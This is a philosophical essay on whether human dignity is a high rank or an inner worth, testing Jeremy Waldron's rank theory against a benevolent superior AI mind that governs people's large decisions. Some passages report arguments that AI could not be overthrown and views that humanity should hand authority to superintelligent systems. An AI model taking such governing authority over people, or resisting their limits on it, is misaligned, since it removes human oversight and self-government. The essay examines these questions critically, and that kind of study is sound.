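# Human dignity as rank or as inner worth, and what a superior mind would change

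## What dignity means and what a superior mind would put in question

Human dignity is a worth or standing that people have simply as human beings, whatever their abilities or place in society. The first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) refers to the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of all members of the human family. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that dignity is a high rank, which nobles once had and everyone has now. Others hold that it is an inner worth that doesn't depend on comparison with anyone else. The difference seldom shows in ordinary life, since both views condemn much the same cruelties, but it would show if there were a mind superior to ours.

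Suppose a mind far more capable than any human looks after people. It wishes them well, feeds them, cures their diseases and keeps the peace. It also makes the large decisions, about what to build and which risks to run, because it decides better than people do. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard something like this as one of the better possible outcomes, a future in which humans become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first convinced that its aims were sound.

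A common complaint is that people would then be well-kept pets. The image dates back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) turns the remark into an argument, using the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing obliges the stronger party to heed the interests and opinions of the weaker. A dog has the run of the house only while its owner allows it, and even a kind owner can easily withdraw that permission.

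Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good. He answers that people living under a power are free only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, and he assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He applies this even to a machine that would certainly never want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes the intuitions behind his theory to their limits. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

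Sparrow bases his argument on freedom and domination, not on dignity. Dignity is a separate question, because a political prisoner may keep dignity after losing all freedom, and a person whom nobody dominates may still put up with insults every day.

### Senses of the word

Dignity in its oldest sense is high rank, which entitles its holder to deference, consideration and protection. A lawyer who shouts abuse at a judge commits contempt of court, an offence against the dignity of the office. The judge's successor will have the same dignity. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) uses the judge as a model and adds that Poland's constitution requires judges' pay to be consistent with the dignity of their office. He also notes that in older usage a king, a bishop and a professor each had a different dignity.

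The sense of dignity as rank comes from Rome, where the Latin *dignitas* ordinarily meant the elevated standing of a person of rank or merit. Cicero's phrase *cum dignitate otium*, leisure with dignity, described the condition of the *optimates*, the leading men of a well-ordered republic. English kept this meaning for a long time, and Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 lists "rank of elevation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, neither the English word nor its Latin and French relatives had any stable use for a worth that all persons have without earning it until after about 1830 to 1850.

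Cicero may be an exception. In *On Duties* he writes that sensual pleasure does not befit the dignity of the human race, and the philosopher Michael Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, treats him as the main classical source of the modern idea. Two scholars cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt this. Miriam Griffin finds little textual support for it, because Roman moralists thought about the duties of the person acting and said little about what others could claim from that person. Stephen Darwall reads the passage as setting a standard for people to live up to, which does not by itself give them rights. The doubters seem to have the stronger case about rights. But even on Rosen's reading, Cicero's dignity is partly a matter of rank, since Cicero introduces it by observing how far human nature surpasses that of cattle.

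Dignity as inner worth is a value that a being has in itself, whatever its position among others. A nurse acts on this idea if she washes a man with advanced dementia, who has no visitors and will not remember her, as carefully as she would wash a cabinet minister. Rosen finds an explicit definition in Thomas Aquinas, for whom dignity "signifies something's goodness on account of itself", and Kant later used the word for a worth beyond any price. People can credit others with inner worth without granting them equal rank. Rosen gives the example of Bishop Bossuet, court preacher to Louis XIV, who preached in 1659 on the "eminent dignity" of the poor. Bossuet meant that the poor had value in their proper place, and he was content for them to stay there.

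Bearing is dignified conduct and self-possession. A man who loses his job unfairly but clears his desk and thanks his colleagues without making a scene shows it, and a defendant in the dock may too. Waldron connects it with upright posture, self-control and a refusal to be abject. Unlike inner worth, it can be lost in an evening. It is also only loosely related to rank, since people of high rank can behave without dignity.

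People also speak of being treated with dignity. Rosen tells of a friend who arrived for treatment at a London cancer hospital and found press photographers fighting for a picture of a dying celebrity. "For God's sake! Give her some dignity!" the friend shouted. She wanted them to put their cameras away. She was hardly asking them to confer a rank, and if every person has inner worth, the dying woman already had hers.

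The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that writers on dignity contradict themselves by saying both that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can. Much of the contradiction disappears once we distinguish rank from inner worth. Slavery destroys people's rank and denies them dignified treatment, but it may leave their inner worth intact. Waldron makes a similar point about a man in a slave society who is legally free but has been chained by mistake. Calling him free both describes his status and demands that others honour it. In *Dignity*, Rosen thinks that people who use the word so often talk past one another because it has several strands of meaning.

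### The argument from rank

The worry about a superior mind can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human dignity is a high rank.
2. How high a rank is depends on who stands above and below it.
3. A superior mind that looks after humanity would stand above it.
4. So humanity's dignity would fall.

Waldron observes that people who set a high value on dignity may mean only that it counts for more than other values, or they may mean that it is a high rank like that of royalty, which brings authority and deference. The argument that a superior mind would threaten human dignity needs the second meaning, because the arrival of such a mind would not make dignity count for less against other values.

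Those who deny the first premise must say what dignity is instead, and they usually say it is inner worth. They must then explain two things. One is what this worth consists in, without relying on comparison. If people have dignity because they surpass cattle, then a mind that surpasses people by as much seems to threaten human dignity, even if the theory calls that dignity inner worth. The other is what degrading treatment damages, given that a person's inner worth stays the same whatever anyone does to them.

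The second premise is that rank is comparative. A standing is comparative if it can change just because others rise or fall, and non-comparative if it cannot. A girl stops being the tallest in her class when a taller one joins, but she is still 150 centimetres tall. Someone who denies the premise holds that rank is like her height in centimetres. On this view, rank is a set of entitlements, and it is high because those entitlements are good. Waldron, who holds that human dignity is noble rank extended to everyone, could take this view, but he would then have to explain why such a standing should still be called a rank.

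The premise joins a claim about those below with a claim about those above, and the argument uses only the second. If a government appoints a field marshal over its generals, each general keeps his pay, his staff and his salute, and the colonels still obey him, but someone can now give him orders. He has lost nothing if rank is a set of entitlements over those below, but has moved down one if it is a place in a hierarchy.

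One can also accept that rank is comparative but deny that a superior mind would rank above humanity. A royal physician knows more medicine than the king and may save his life, but remains his servant because the king can dismiss him. On this view, ability and rank are separate scales. Anyone who holds it must then describe an arrangement in which people would keep the higher rank. Sparrow considers an AI that serves as "executive rather than legislature" and carries out what people have decided. He rejects this arrangement because a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would serve only as long as it chose to.

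Someone might also accept all three premises and the conclusion. How much would then be lost depends partly on whether the dignity that has fallen belongs to individuals or to the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Kateb distinguishes the status of individual human beings from the "stature" of the species, which he thinks is beyond comparison with that of any other. A superior mind would plainly threaten species dignity, the standing claimed for humanity as a whole because of what sets it apart. Each person's claims on every other person might survive that loss intact, but they might not. The preamble to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that human rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", and if that dignity is a rank that has dropped, the rights have lost some of their support even though nobody has repealed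 them.

### Outranked, governed, demeaned

"Above" in the third premise is ambiguous, because a person can be below another in at least three ways. She is outranked, in the sense used here, if she has less ability than the other, governed if she is under the other's authority, and demeaned if the other treats her as if she matters less.

A good surgeon outranks his patient in the sense that he knows far more about her illness and is far more skilled at treating it. He does not govern her, since she can refuse the operation and go home, and he does not demean her if he explains the risks honestly and listens to her answers. Now suppose that the patient is the more distinguished surgeon, and that he discusses her with his students in front of her as if she were not there, calling her "the gallbladder in bed four". He has demeaned her, although he does not outrank her and does not govern her,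 since she can still refuse and leave.

A king may be a dull boy of fifteen who inherited the throne, and half his subjects may surpass him in every ability that matters. If he hears their petitions courteously and gives them their due, he governs abler people without demeaning them. Such descriptions of government deserve some suspicion, because those who govern have always liked them. In an encyclical of 1880, Leo XIII told wives to obey their husbands as companions and not as servants, so that their obedience should lack neither honour nor dignity. Rosen remarks that the dignity here belongs to the obedience and does nothing to raise the wife, so the word "dignity" makes subordination respectable.

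A benevolent superior mind outranks people by definition and governs them in the large decisions, but nobody means to demean them. The pets complaint is that they would be demeaned all the same. The complaint has some merit, because being outranked, being governed and being demeaned tend to occur together in practice. Waldron lists detention, hospitalisation and military captivity as settings in which others control nearly all of a person's living situation, and these are where bans on degrading treatment matter most. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs work to please their owners. He invokes what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Pandering would first damage people's bearing. Whether it would also affect their rank or inner worth depends on what those are.

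Whether AI should govern people became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. Amodei wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy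 or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the report's framing uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, a distinction that allows people to accept help from a more able system without being ruled by it.

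## Dignity as noble rank extended to everyone

In his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in April 2009, Waldron gave the fullest modern defence of the premise that human dignity is a high rank. He had tried out the idea in *Dignity and Rank* (2007), an article in memory of Gregory Vlastos, the scholar of ancient philosophy from whom he took his central image. The theory is useful for the case of a superior mind because it divides dignity into particular rights and powers, so we can ask whether each would survive the arrival of such a mind.

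### A status and its incidents

Waldron starts from law, whereas moral philosophers usually settle what dignity is and then check how well the drafters of constitutions and treaties have expressed it. He points out that philosophers describe dignity as a status, and that status is a legal idea. A legal status is a position, such as monarch, bankrupt, soldier or child, that carries a particular set of rights, duties, powers and disabilities, called its incidents.

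Waldron again uses the judge as his model. Someone who had only the gown, the formal modes of address and the protection against contempt would not really be a judge. A judge's status also includes the role of hearing cases, deciding them and answering for the decisions. Waldron thinks human dignity has the same structure. Bans on degrading treatment protect it, but they are only a part of it.

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that "status" was merely an abbreviation for a list of rights and duties. Waldron, drawing on Jeremy Bentham, answers that a status also has an underlying reason that explains why those rights and duties belong together. For example, children cannot make most contracts, and their parents must provide for them. Each rule helps explain the other, and children's need for care explains both. Given such a reason, lawmakers can add or drop rules as circumstances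 change. Waldron's theory therefore doesn't fix the set of rights and duties that come with dignity, and people living under a superior mind might need some that nobody has thought of yet.

Waldron holds that dignity is a status made up of rights, not a goal that rights serve. The philosopher James Griffin sometimes writes as if rights were a means to dignity. For instance, he writes that people have a right to welfare because they cannot direct their own lives when they are hungry. If that is the point of the right, a superior mind that found a better means to the same end would have a reason to drop the right. On Waldron's view, removing any of these rights would take away part of people's dignity, however well they fared afterwards.

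Waldron also separates status from value. The fitting response to something valuable is to protect, promote or at least treasure it, while the fitting response to a person of rank is to respect and defer to them. A museum looks after a Vermeer by keeping it behind glass at a steady temperature, but a clerk who looked after a judge by keeping her warm, fed and out of the courtroom would insult her. For this reason Waldron sets aside Kant's definition of dignity as a worth beyond price, though he allows that people may have their rank because of their worth.

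This makes the complaint about pets more precise. A mind that treasured human beings above everything else might respond correctly to their value but not to their rank, as an owner may dote on a dog without ever deferring to it. But the contrast is less sharp than Waldron makes it, because someone who understands dignity as inner worth can reply that the right way to value a person, unlike a painting, is to listen to her.

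### One caste, and a high one

Waldron hypothesizes that the modern idea of human dignity came from an "upwards equalization of rank", in which people now try to give everyone something of the respect that nobles once expected. He cites James Whitman's work on European law for this process. Vlastos had earlier suggested that a modern society of equals is more like a caste society in which every man is a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, than like a society without castes.

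To show what is odd about such a society, Vlastos imagined someone who understood only merit and judged people by what they had done and how useful their skills were. This person would be puzzled by a rank that people get merely by being born and keep for life. Even most caste societies let a few people rise for rare merit or sink for extreme wrongdoing, but in a modern democracy, Vlastos wrote, no court can sentence even a criminal to second-class citizenship. That was too generous to the United States, where the amendment that abolished slavery made an exception for the punishment of crime, as Waldron notes.

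Vlastos also held that extending first-class citizenship to everyone leaves its privileges as substantial as before, even though the rank no longer distinguishes anybody. If an airline moved all its passengers into first class, they would all get the extra legroom, though none could feel superior about it. Waldron thinks a standing shared this widely should still be called a rank.

A superior mind would outrank every human being on merit, but that alone would not lower a rank that people never held on merit. The trouble comes from Waldron's distinction between two types of legal status. Condition-statuses attach to situations that anyone might be in, such as childhood, bankruptcy or living abroad as an alien. Sortal-statuses divide people permanently according to the sort of person they are. Examples include slavery, villeinage and the racial classifications of apartheid South Africa. For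 Waldron, the principle of human dignity is that there is only one sort of human person.

The word "human" matters there, because a superior mind would be a different sort of being. If the law gave it authority over people because of what it is and what they are, sortal-status would return, with all of humanity on the lower side. A child with a guardian has a condition-status, but the child grows up. Following John Locke, Waldron compares children to the heirs of a title, who do not yet hold the rank but are born to it. People under the permanent guardianship of a superior mind would never come to hold that rank, so it would be hard to describe their position as the same kind of status.

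Waldron thinks ordinary people have gained a great deal from equal high rank. In his view, anyone who takes that rank seriously will see a punch thrown at a bricklayer as something like an assault on a prince, a kind of sacrilege. If an Englishman's home is his castle, as the proverb has it, the tenant of a small flat has the same security against intruders and searches as a lord in his fortress. A captured knight could once hope for chivalrous treatment, while his enemies abused and probably slaughtered the common soldiers taken with him. The Geneva Conventions now forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against any detainee. Waldron contrasts this with the film *The Bridge on the River Kwai* (1957), in which a British colonel suffers a great deal for insisting that he and his officers are exempt from manual labour, though private soldiers are not.

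The vote is the hardest of the examples. A nobleman might insist that the king consult him on great affairs of state. When everyone has that privilege, each person has only one vote among tens of millions, and citizens complain that it means nothing. Waldron replies that each voter should still regard it as the entitlement of a peer of the realm. He accepts that some privileges should not be extended at all, such as the *droit du seigneur*, a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenants' brides.

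Waldron also describes a case from 1606, in which serjeants stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in London and arrested her over an alleged debt of £1,000. They held her for seven or eight days, until she paid. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful because nobody could arrest a countess for debt, and it imposed a severe sentence on the creditor and the serjeants. A commoner would have had no such protection, but today, Waldron observes, creditors cannot have anyone imprisoned for debt.

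### How law treats people of rank

Particular protections of dignity can be withdrawn. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as its test for discrimination because it found the idea abstract and hard to apply. Waldron therefore looks for respect for rank in the ordinary working of law, where it should be harder to remove, and finds it in four practices.

One is self-application, in which people apply published rules to their own conduct without waiting for officials to force them, as when a driver stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning. Governing this way is different from herding cows with a cattle prod. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a government which judges people by secret or retrospective laws affronts their dignity as responsible agents. Waldron adds that one might see such self-command as an aristocratic virtue, in contrast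 to the behaviour of those who need threats or the lash, and that the law now expects it of everyone.

Many laws also require people to use judgement. A legislature can tell drivers to travel at a reasonable speed in fog and leave them to work out what that is, rather than order them to slow down by 15 miles an hour whenever visibility falls below a hundred metres. Ordinary people then do for themselves what a judge would otherwise do for them, and Waldron says that in this respect they have the dignity of judges.

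When a dispute does need an official decision, the parties get a hearing, where they present evidence, question the other side's witnesses and put their case to a tribunal that has to answer their arguments in the reasons it gives. A court deciding what to do about a person has that person's point of view to consider, whereas a council deciding what to do about a rabid dog or a dilapidated house has only its own. Waldron follows the legal ethicist David Luban in holding that many people need lawyers to speak for them because they cannot speak well for themselves.

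The last practice is argument about what the law is. Lawyers and judges try to make sense of the law as a whole, and a litigant can use this by showing that her position fits the law's general spirit better than her opponent's. She can do so only because she can understand why her rulers govern her as they do.

Waldron concedes the objection that the law also locks people up and, in some countries, kills them. He supplies some of the evidence himself, including devices with which American judges could give misbehaving defendants electric shocks. He replies that legal procedures involve a commitment to respect people, and that officials' violations don't prove the commitment was never made. He also thinks the commitment to dignity matters most where power is coercive. Officials must follow these procedures even when that makes their task harder, and sometimes they must accept defeat, as a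 prosecutor does when a jury acquits. A superior mind could easily imitate the procedures, but it is less clear that it could ever lose a case.

### The incidents under a superior mind

Suppose a superior mind governs a country well. It has worked out that a river will flood within ten years and decides to clear a village to make room for a channel. One villager, a beekeeper, does not want to leave.

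Her right to bodily inviolability could survive. The mind can leave her body alone however much cleverer it is than she is, and it can do so out of something like reverence. If it were tempted to override this right, the motive would be kindness. If she has an early cancer and refuses surgery, the mind knows better than any surgeon how the refusal will harm her, but it could still accept her decision, as surgeons do. Her home would be about as safe from seizure as it is now, since governments already take houses to build reservoirs and railways.

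The countess's captors had to answer to a court, but the beekeeper would have no such remedy. Her protection would last only as long as the superior mind chose, as Sparrow says of the dog's freedom to roam the house. Her right would forbid the same things as the countess's, but it would be less secure.

Protection from insult could also survive if the mind upheld it. Nobles once had a special right to sue people who insulted them. In 1606 the Earl of Lincoln sued a man for calling him "a base earl, and a paltry lord", and two of the judges thought he could sue over these words because he was a nobleman, though a commoner could not have. Many countries now forbid abuse that brings racial or ethnic groups into public contempt. The mind could enforce such laws among people and speak to the beekeeper with perfect courtesy.

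The harder case is an arrangement that is itself insulting. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that discrimination assaults people's dignity because it assumes that they are inferior. A rule that leaves flood planning to the mind also assumes that people are inferior, but only at flood planning, where the assumption is correct. The mind would demean the beekeeper if it also gave her interests less weight. Waldron quotes an Oxford philosopher, Hastings Rashdall, who argued in 1907 that individuals or races with "higher capacities" have a right to more than equal consideration. Rashdall used this principle to justify sacrificing the well-being of Chinese and black people to that of a smaller number of whites. If the principle were applied to a superior mind, every human being would be in the position Rashdall assigned to Chinese and black people. The arrangement is therefore compatible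 with human dignity only if the mind rejects the principle.

A hearing would keep its substance in some disputes and only its form in others. If the beekeeper quarrels with a neighbour about a boundary, the mind might be the best judge either of them could hope for. If she objects to the clearance, the mind is both the judge and a party to the dispute. It can still let her speak and give her its reasons, but it may have predicted every word she says. Even then the hearing would have some point, because she would have explained herself to someone who had to reply. But it would be more than a formality only if something she said could change the result. For example, she might say that she would rather risk the flood than leave, and the mind might treat that choice as hers to make.

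People could easily apply the law to themselves if it consisted of clear rules, which the superior mind could publish and trust them to follow. Standards, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, would be harder to preserve because applying them takes judgement. In fog, the mind could tell every driver the safest speed from one second to the next, or slow the cars itself. Fewer people would die, but drivers would have nothing left to judge. Even if the mind left the old standard in force and accepted the extra deaths, a sensible driver would ask it for the safest speed. The standard would remain law, but people would stop using their own judgement to apply it.

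Legal argument would be harmed more. If the flood plan fits with a thousand other measures for reasons no human can follow, the beekeeper can still obey the law, but she can't use it to argue her case. Another superior mind might act as her lawyer, but she would have to trust its account of what it had said for her.

People would lose the right to be consulted. The mind might poll them and take an interest in the answers, but by supposition it makes the large decisions itself. The American judge Learned Hand described this loss in his Holmes Lectures at Harvard, which The New Republic's *The Craftsman and the Nihilist* dates to 1958. He was criticizing judges' readiness to strike down laws. The New York Review of Books reports him saying that he would find it "most irksome to be ruled by a bevy of Platonic Guardians", the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic*, even if he knew how to choose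 them, which he did not. A mind known to be wise and benevolent would answer the worry about choosing, but being ruled by it would still be irksome.

In the passage that Waldron cites, Hand explains that he would miss having, "at least theoretically, some part in the direction of public affairs". He knew that his own vote determined nothing, but he enjoyed the sense of a common venture at the polls. Waldron is inclined to prefer this view to the gloomier one of the French writer Benjamin Constant, who thought that the modern voter is lost in the multitude and almost never perceives his influence.

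Votes decide elections together, though hardly any vote decides one alone. Rule by a superior mind would end that shared power, even if it could hardly take from Hand an individual influence he admitted he never had. Hand also foresaw the retort that a sheep in the flock may feel something like his satisfaction, and he replied, after Saint Francis, "My brother, the Sheep." With this joke he allows that people can feel they belong to a common venture without having any part in directing it. A superior mind could probably give people that feeling. But it could let them direct the venture only by leaving the large decisions to them, and then it would be advising them rather than governing.

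In this example the protections largely survive and the share in government does not. The judges of 1606 described a rank of this kind when they said that the Countess of Rutland could not sit in Parliament because of her sex, but was still a peer of the realm and could not be arrested for debt. On the rank theory, people under a benevolent superior mind would have a dignity rather like hers, high and well protected but with no share in government. That is much more than a pet has, but less than Waldron has in mind, since he likens the rank that everyone now holds more to that of someone who gives commands than to that of someone who obeys them.

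### Whether a legal rank needs a moral basis

Anything the beekeeper keeps depends on the mind honouring her rank, and the theory doesn't yet explain why the mind should. A legislature that confers a rank can also abolish it. Courts can establish that the law gives everyone high standing, but that does not show that everyone ought to have it, and a mind with the power to rewrite the law would want to know whether they should.

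Rosen, who replied to the lectures at Berkeley, asks who people are to decide on human equality, if it is only something they have decided on, and why their choice should bind anyone. He doubts that Waldron holds so crude a view, but the theory still seems to him to rely on itself for its justification. He also asks who "everyone" is, and whether it includes embryos and people in a persistent vegetative state. The comparison with heirs covers children, but it does little for someone who will never inherit.

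Rosen separately argues that dignity cannot support all human rights. Insult, degradation and contempt are failures to express respect, so the harm they do is symbolic. If injuries to dignity are of this kind, either every violation of a human right is essentially symbolic or some rights rest on something else. Rosen accepts the second alternative, because torture causes terrible pain as well as humiliation, and the worst thing the Nazis did to the Jews was to murder them. His argument is partly reassuring about the benevolent mind. It would neither torture nor murder, and the harms left over might be real without being the gravest. But not all of them would be symbolic, since someone who can no longer take part in choosing her government has lost a power, however respectfully the mind took it from her.

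Waldron draws on Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens to suggest that legal dignity may serve a purpose without a moral dignity underlying it. The Athenians treated free male citizens as equals in the assembly and on juries, without believing that they were equal by nature, because this allowed a kind of political community that they could not otherwise have had. Waldron adds that critics can hold a legal system to the commitments in its own rules and procedures, so they do not always need an outside standard.

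He has been cautious about how much dignity can support. In *Is Dignity the Foundation of Human Rights?* (2015) he writes that dignity may still matter to human rights even if the strict claim that it is their foundation fails. The abstract of his paper *What do Philosophers Have Against Human Dignity?* calls the concept a work in progress and describes dignity as a "moral/legal status", which gives morality a larger place than the lectures did. His chapter *Human Dignity* (2025) speaks of the "underlying status and authority" of the ordinary people for whose sake constitutions exist. An underlying status sounds like one that the framers of a constitution recognise rather than create.

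The Athenian answer works among people who need one another. Citizens who wanted to govern themselves had a reason to treat each other as equals because they could not govern alone. A superior mind could run the country without the beekeeper's help, so it would lack that reason. If it had written new laws that contained no promises, no one could accuse it of breaking any. It would need another reason to give human beings a high rank. The most likely reason is one that Waldron allows in passing, that people have their rank because of their worth. In that case, the dignity of rank depends on inner worth.

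## Whether a high rank needs someone below it

"High" is ordinarily a comparative word. If everyone holds the high rank that Waldron describes, it is fair to ask what that rank is higher than, and whether it would still be high with a superior mind above it. The argument from rank assumes, as its second premise, that a rank's height depends on who stands above and below it.

### Place and entitlements

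A place in an order is comparative by definition, but most entitlements that come with a rank are not. A general keeps his pay and his salute when a field marshal joins the army above him. An entitlement is comparative only if it refers to other people's positions, as the right to enter a banquet first does.

The same holds for kinds of beings. The theologian Richard Hooker wrote in 1594 that stones are "in dignitie of nature inferior to plants". Waldron takes this line from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and adds the rest of the ranking himself, with beasts above plants, humans above beasts, then angels, and God at the top. Humans are therefore fourth from the bottom and third from the top of six kinds. If a superior mind takes a place between humans and angels, humans are still fourth from the bottom but drop from third to fourth from the top. Angels move from fifth to sixth from the bottom,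 although nothing has happened to them. For someone who believes in neither God nor angels, humans drop from first to second, which sounds worse but is also a drop of one place.

None of this changes anyone's entitlements unless the ranking comes with a rule about what higher beings may do to lower ones, as it often has. Waldron quotes John Locke's argument that people may not destroy one another as if they existed for one another's use, "as the inferior ranks of creatures are for ours". Locke treats humans as equals because they share a species, a rank and similar faculties. His argument leaves open whether a being of higher rank and greater faculties could claim the use of humans. Such a being would change people's entitlements only by gaining authority over them, not merely by ranking above them.

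Writers on human dignity have mostly defined human rank by comparison with what is below it. Cicero compared people with cattle, and Locke compares them with the creatures they use. Hooker's phrase about stones is an exception, since it places them by what is above them. Waldron, like Cicero and Locke, makes the comparison with something lower when he says that the standard legal status is now more like an earldom than the status of a peasant. But an earl also had marquises, dukes and a monarch above him, and nobody thought that this left him without dignity.

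### When everybody's somebody

If "high" means higher than someone else, a rank that everyone holds cannot be high. In Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Gondoliers*, two gondoliers govern a kingdom on egalitarian principles and promise that the noble lord who rules the state and the noble lord who cleans the plate will be equal. The Grand Inquisitor objects that "When everybody's somebody, nobody's anybody." Rosen quotes the line as a fair statement of this objection, which also has more solemn versions. One of them claims that applying a word that implies a contrast to everyone merely hides the contrast.

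Rosen sides with the gondoliers and sees nothing incoherent in the idea that everyone should have a high rank. He argues that this would be absurd only if status were nothing more than the difference between superior and inferior, and he thinks there is more to it. He adds that equality has not always come from raising everyone to the higher rank. Throughout his reply he calls Waldron "Jeremy", as a friend would. Superiors once called inferiors by their first names, and inferiors could not do the same in return. Nobody minds that everyone is now addressed as inferiors once were.

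Rosen shows that a universal rank is possible, but how much of the old rank survives depends on the privilege. Sumptuary laws once reserved certain clothes for certain ranks. If a parliament lets everyone wear silk, the privilege of wearing it disappears. Precedence also disappears when everyone has it. The Countess of Rutland's immunity from arrest for debt, by contrast, protected her just as well after commoners acquired it.

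Trial by one's peers is an intermediate case. In 1215, Magna Carta gave earls and barons the right to be fined only by their peers, and nobles long kept the right not to be tried by a jury of commoners. They objected to being judged by inferiors, so once nobody is inferior, any panel of citizens would be acceptable. A superior mind serving as judge would also satisfy that objection, though it would hardly be a peer.

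Deference is harder to extend to everyone, because it seems to need one person who yields and another who doesn't. Waldron accepts what he calls a paradox, that "we all look up to each other from a position of upright equality". Two people at a door can each invite the other to go first, but one eventually has to go through. If deference means hearing people out and taking their claims seriously, however, everyone can owe it to everyone. The objection from emptiness therefore applies to precedence and exclusiveness but not to protection and a hearing, which are the parts of rank that matter most to Waldron.

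A rank can also be extended to more people without reaching everybody. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013) the Supreme Court considered a widow whose marriage to a woman was valid under New York law. Federal law did not recognise the marriage and denied her the marital exemption from estate tax. The Court struck down the federal definition of marriage and said that New York had conferred on such couples "a dignity and status of immense import". In *Rank Among Equals*, a review of Waldron's published lectures, McJunkin (2015) takes the case as a sign that American judges do treat dignity as a status. Couples who already had the exemption lost nothing when others gained it. But two people who had lived together for forty years without marrying still did not qualify, and marriage still ranked above whatever status they had.

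It is harder to say whether people can have an aristocrat's dignity without an aristocrat's contempt for inferiors. McJunkin, drawing on feminist and queer theory, worries that a story about extending aristocratic privilege may entrench the norms that keep people unequal. The worry is plausible because people who join a high rank late receive rights that its earlier members designed for themselves, and they may also learn to look down on those who have not yet joined.

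McJunkin also reports that two commentators in the book, Don Herzog and Wai Chee Dimock, were most persuaded by the lectures' idea that people apply the law to themselves. Herzog agrees wholly that the law ascribes dignity to people when it credits them with self-command, and Dimock found the point especially striking. Self-command does not require anyone of lower rank, since a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road is not looking down on anybody. But McJunkin observes that self-command resembles Kant's idea of rational autonomy as much as it resembles a monarch's right to self-rule. If so, the part of aristocratic dignity that is easiest to separate from contempt has the least to do with rank.

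According to McJunkin, Waldron replies in the same book that he does need the idea of hierarchy, because he claims that everyone should now have the dignity that belonged to the top level of an earlier one. The lower ranks would then no longer need to exist. For comparison, a city's poor families might once have lived in cellars and its rich ones on the third floor. If everyone then moved to the third floor, their flats would still be high, because people measure height from the street, not from their neighbours. Adding a fourth floor wouldn't bring them any nearer the street. On Waldron's reply, a superior mind likewise wouldn't lower people's rank, because the hierarchy that gave the rank its content didn't include such a mind. The reply does less to address contempt, because it leaves open which of the old upper rank's manners everyone should now adopt.

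Etinson (2019), in *On 'aristocratic' dignity*, separates the idea from aristocrats more directly. He is replying to the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who wants to defend moral equality without appealing to dignity. Etinson compares dignity to honour or respectability, a raised status that everyone can have, just as every household on a street can be respectable. He adds that one person may hold several dignities at once. An impeached judge or a sacked professor loses one of them but keeps human dignity, which sets a minimum below which nobody's social conditions may fall.

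Etinson also borrows a distinction from Pablo Gilabert. Status dignity entitles a person to dignified treatment, and condition dignity is the state of enjoying it. A prisoner under torture has lost condition dignity but keeps status dignity, and so has a complaint against the torturer. By the same reasoning, a superior mind could replace every judge and minister, and they would lose the dignity of their office but keep their human dignity. Placing something above humans would not lower the status they all share. But it is odd to call that status high unless something ranks below it.

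### Not a dog

Accounts of dignity as a high rank usually place animals below it. Edmund Burke, lamenting the treatment of Marie Antoinette, feared that without distinctions of rank a queen would be only a woman, and a woman only an animal, "and an animal not of the highest order". Waldron answers that everyone can be raised to roughly the queen's rank, so that abusing the most despised prisoner becomes as shocking as assaulting her. They disagree about where people would end up without those distinctions, but both put animals at the bottom. Waldron says that even when the law coerces people of rank, it does not herd them like cattle, break them like horses or beat them like dumb animals.

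In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf wrote that the word "man" contains a certain dignity, and that the most effective answer to a rude insult is that one is "not a dog or a beast but as much a man as you". Bacin (2015), in *Kant's Idea of Human Dignity*, quotes the retort together with Kari Saastamoinen's view that Pufendorf meant only superiority over other creatures and had no notion of absolute worth. Bacin accepts that the dignity is a superiority to other creatures, but stresses that Pufendorf derives rights from it. Pufendorf argues that all people share human nature equally and that nobody can live in society with someone who does not esteem him at least as a man, so everyone must treat others as natural equals.

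The retort makes two claims. The first, that the speaker is not a dog, is true whoever is listening. The second, that he is "as much a man as you", works only against another human being, because it appeals to something they share. Said to a superior mind, it would be false or beside the point. The mind might agree that he is not a dog and reply that it has been treating him as a human all along. To answer that, he would need something he shares with the mind. One candidate, suggested by Pufendorf's reasoning, is that they have to live together. But the mind may not need his company or co-operation in the way he needs his neighbours'.

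McJunkin points out that human dignity, as Waldron understands it, is itself a sortal-status, as slavery was. A status of this type implies at least two sorts. Waldron recognizes only one sort of human, so the other sort has to be outside humanity.

### Rashdall and a ranking of minds

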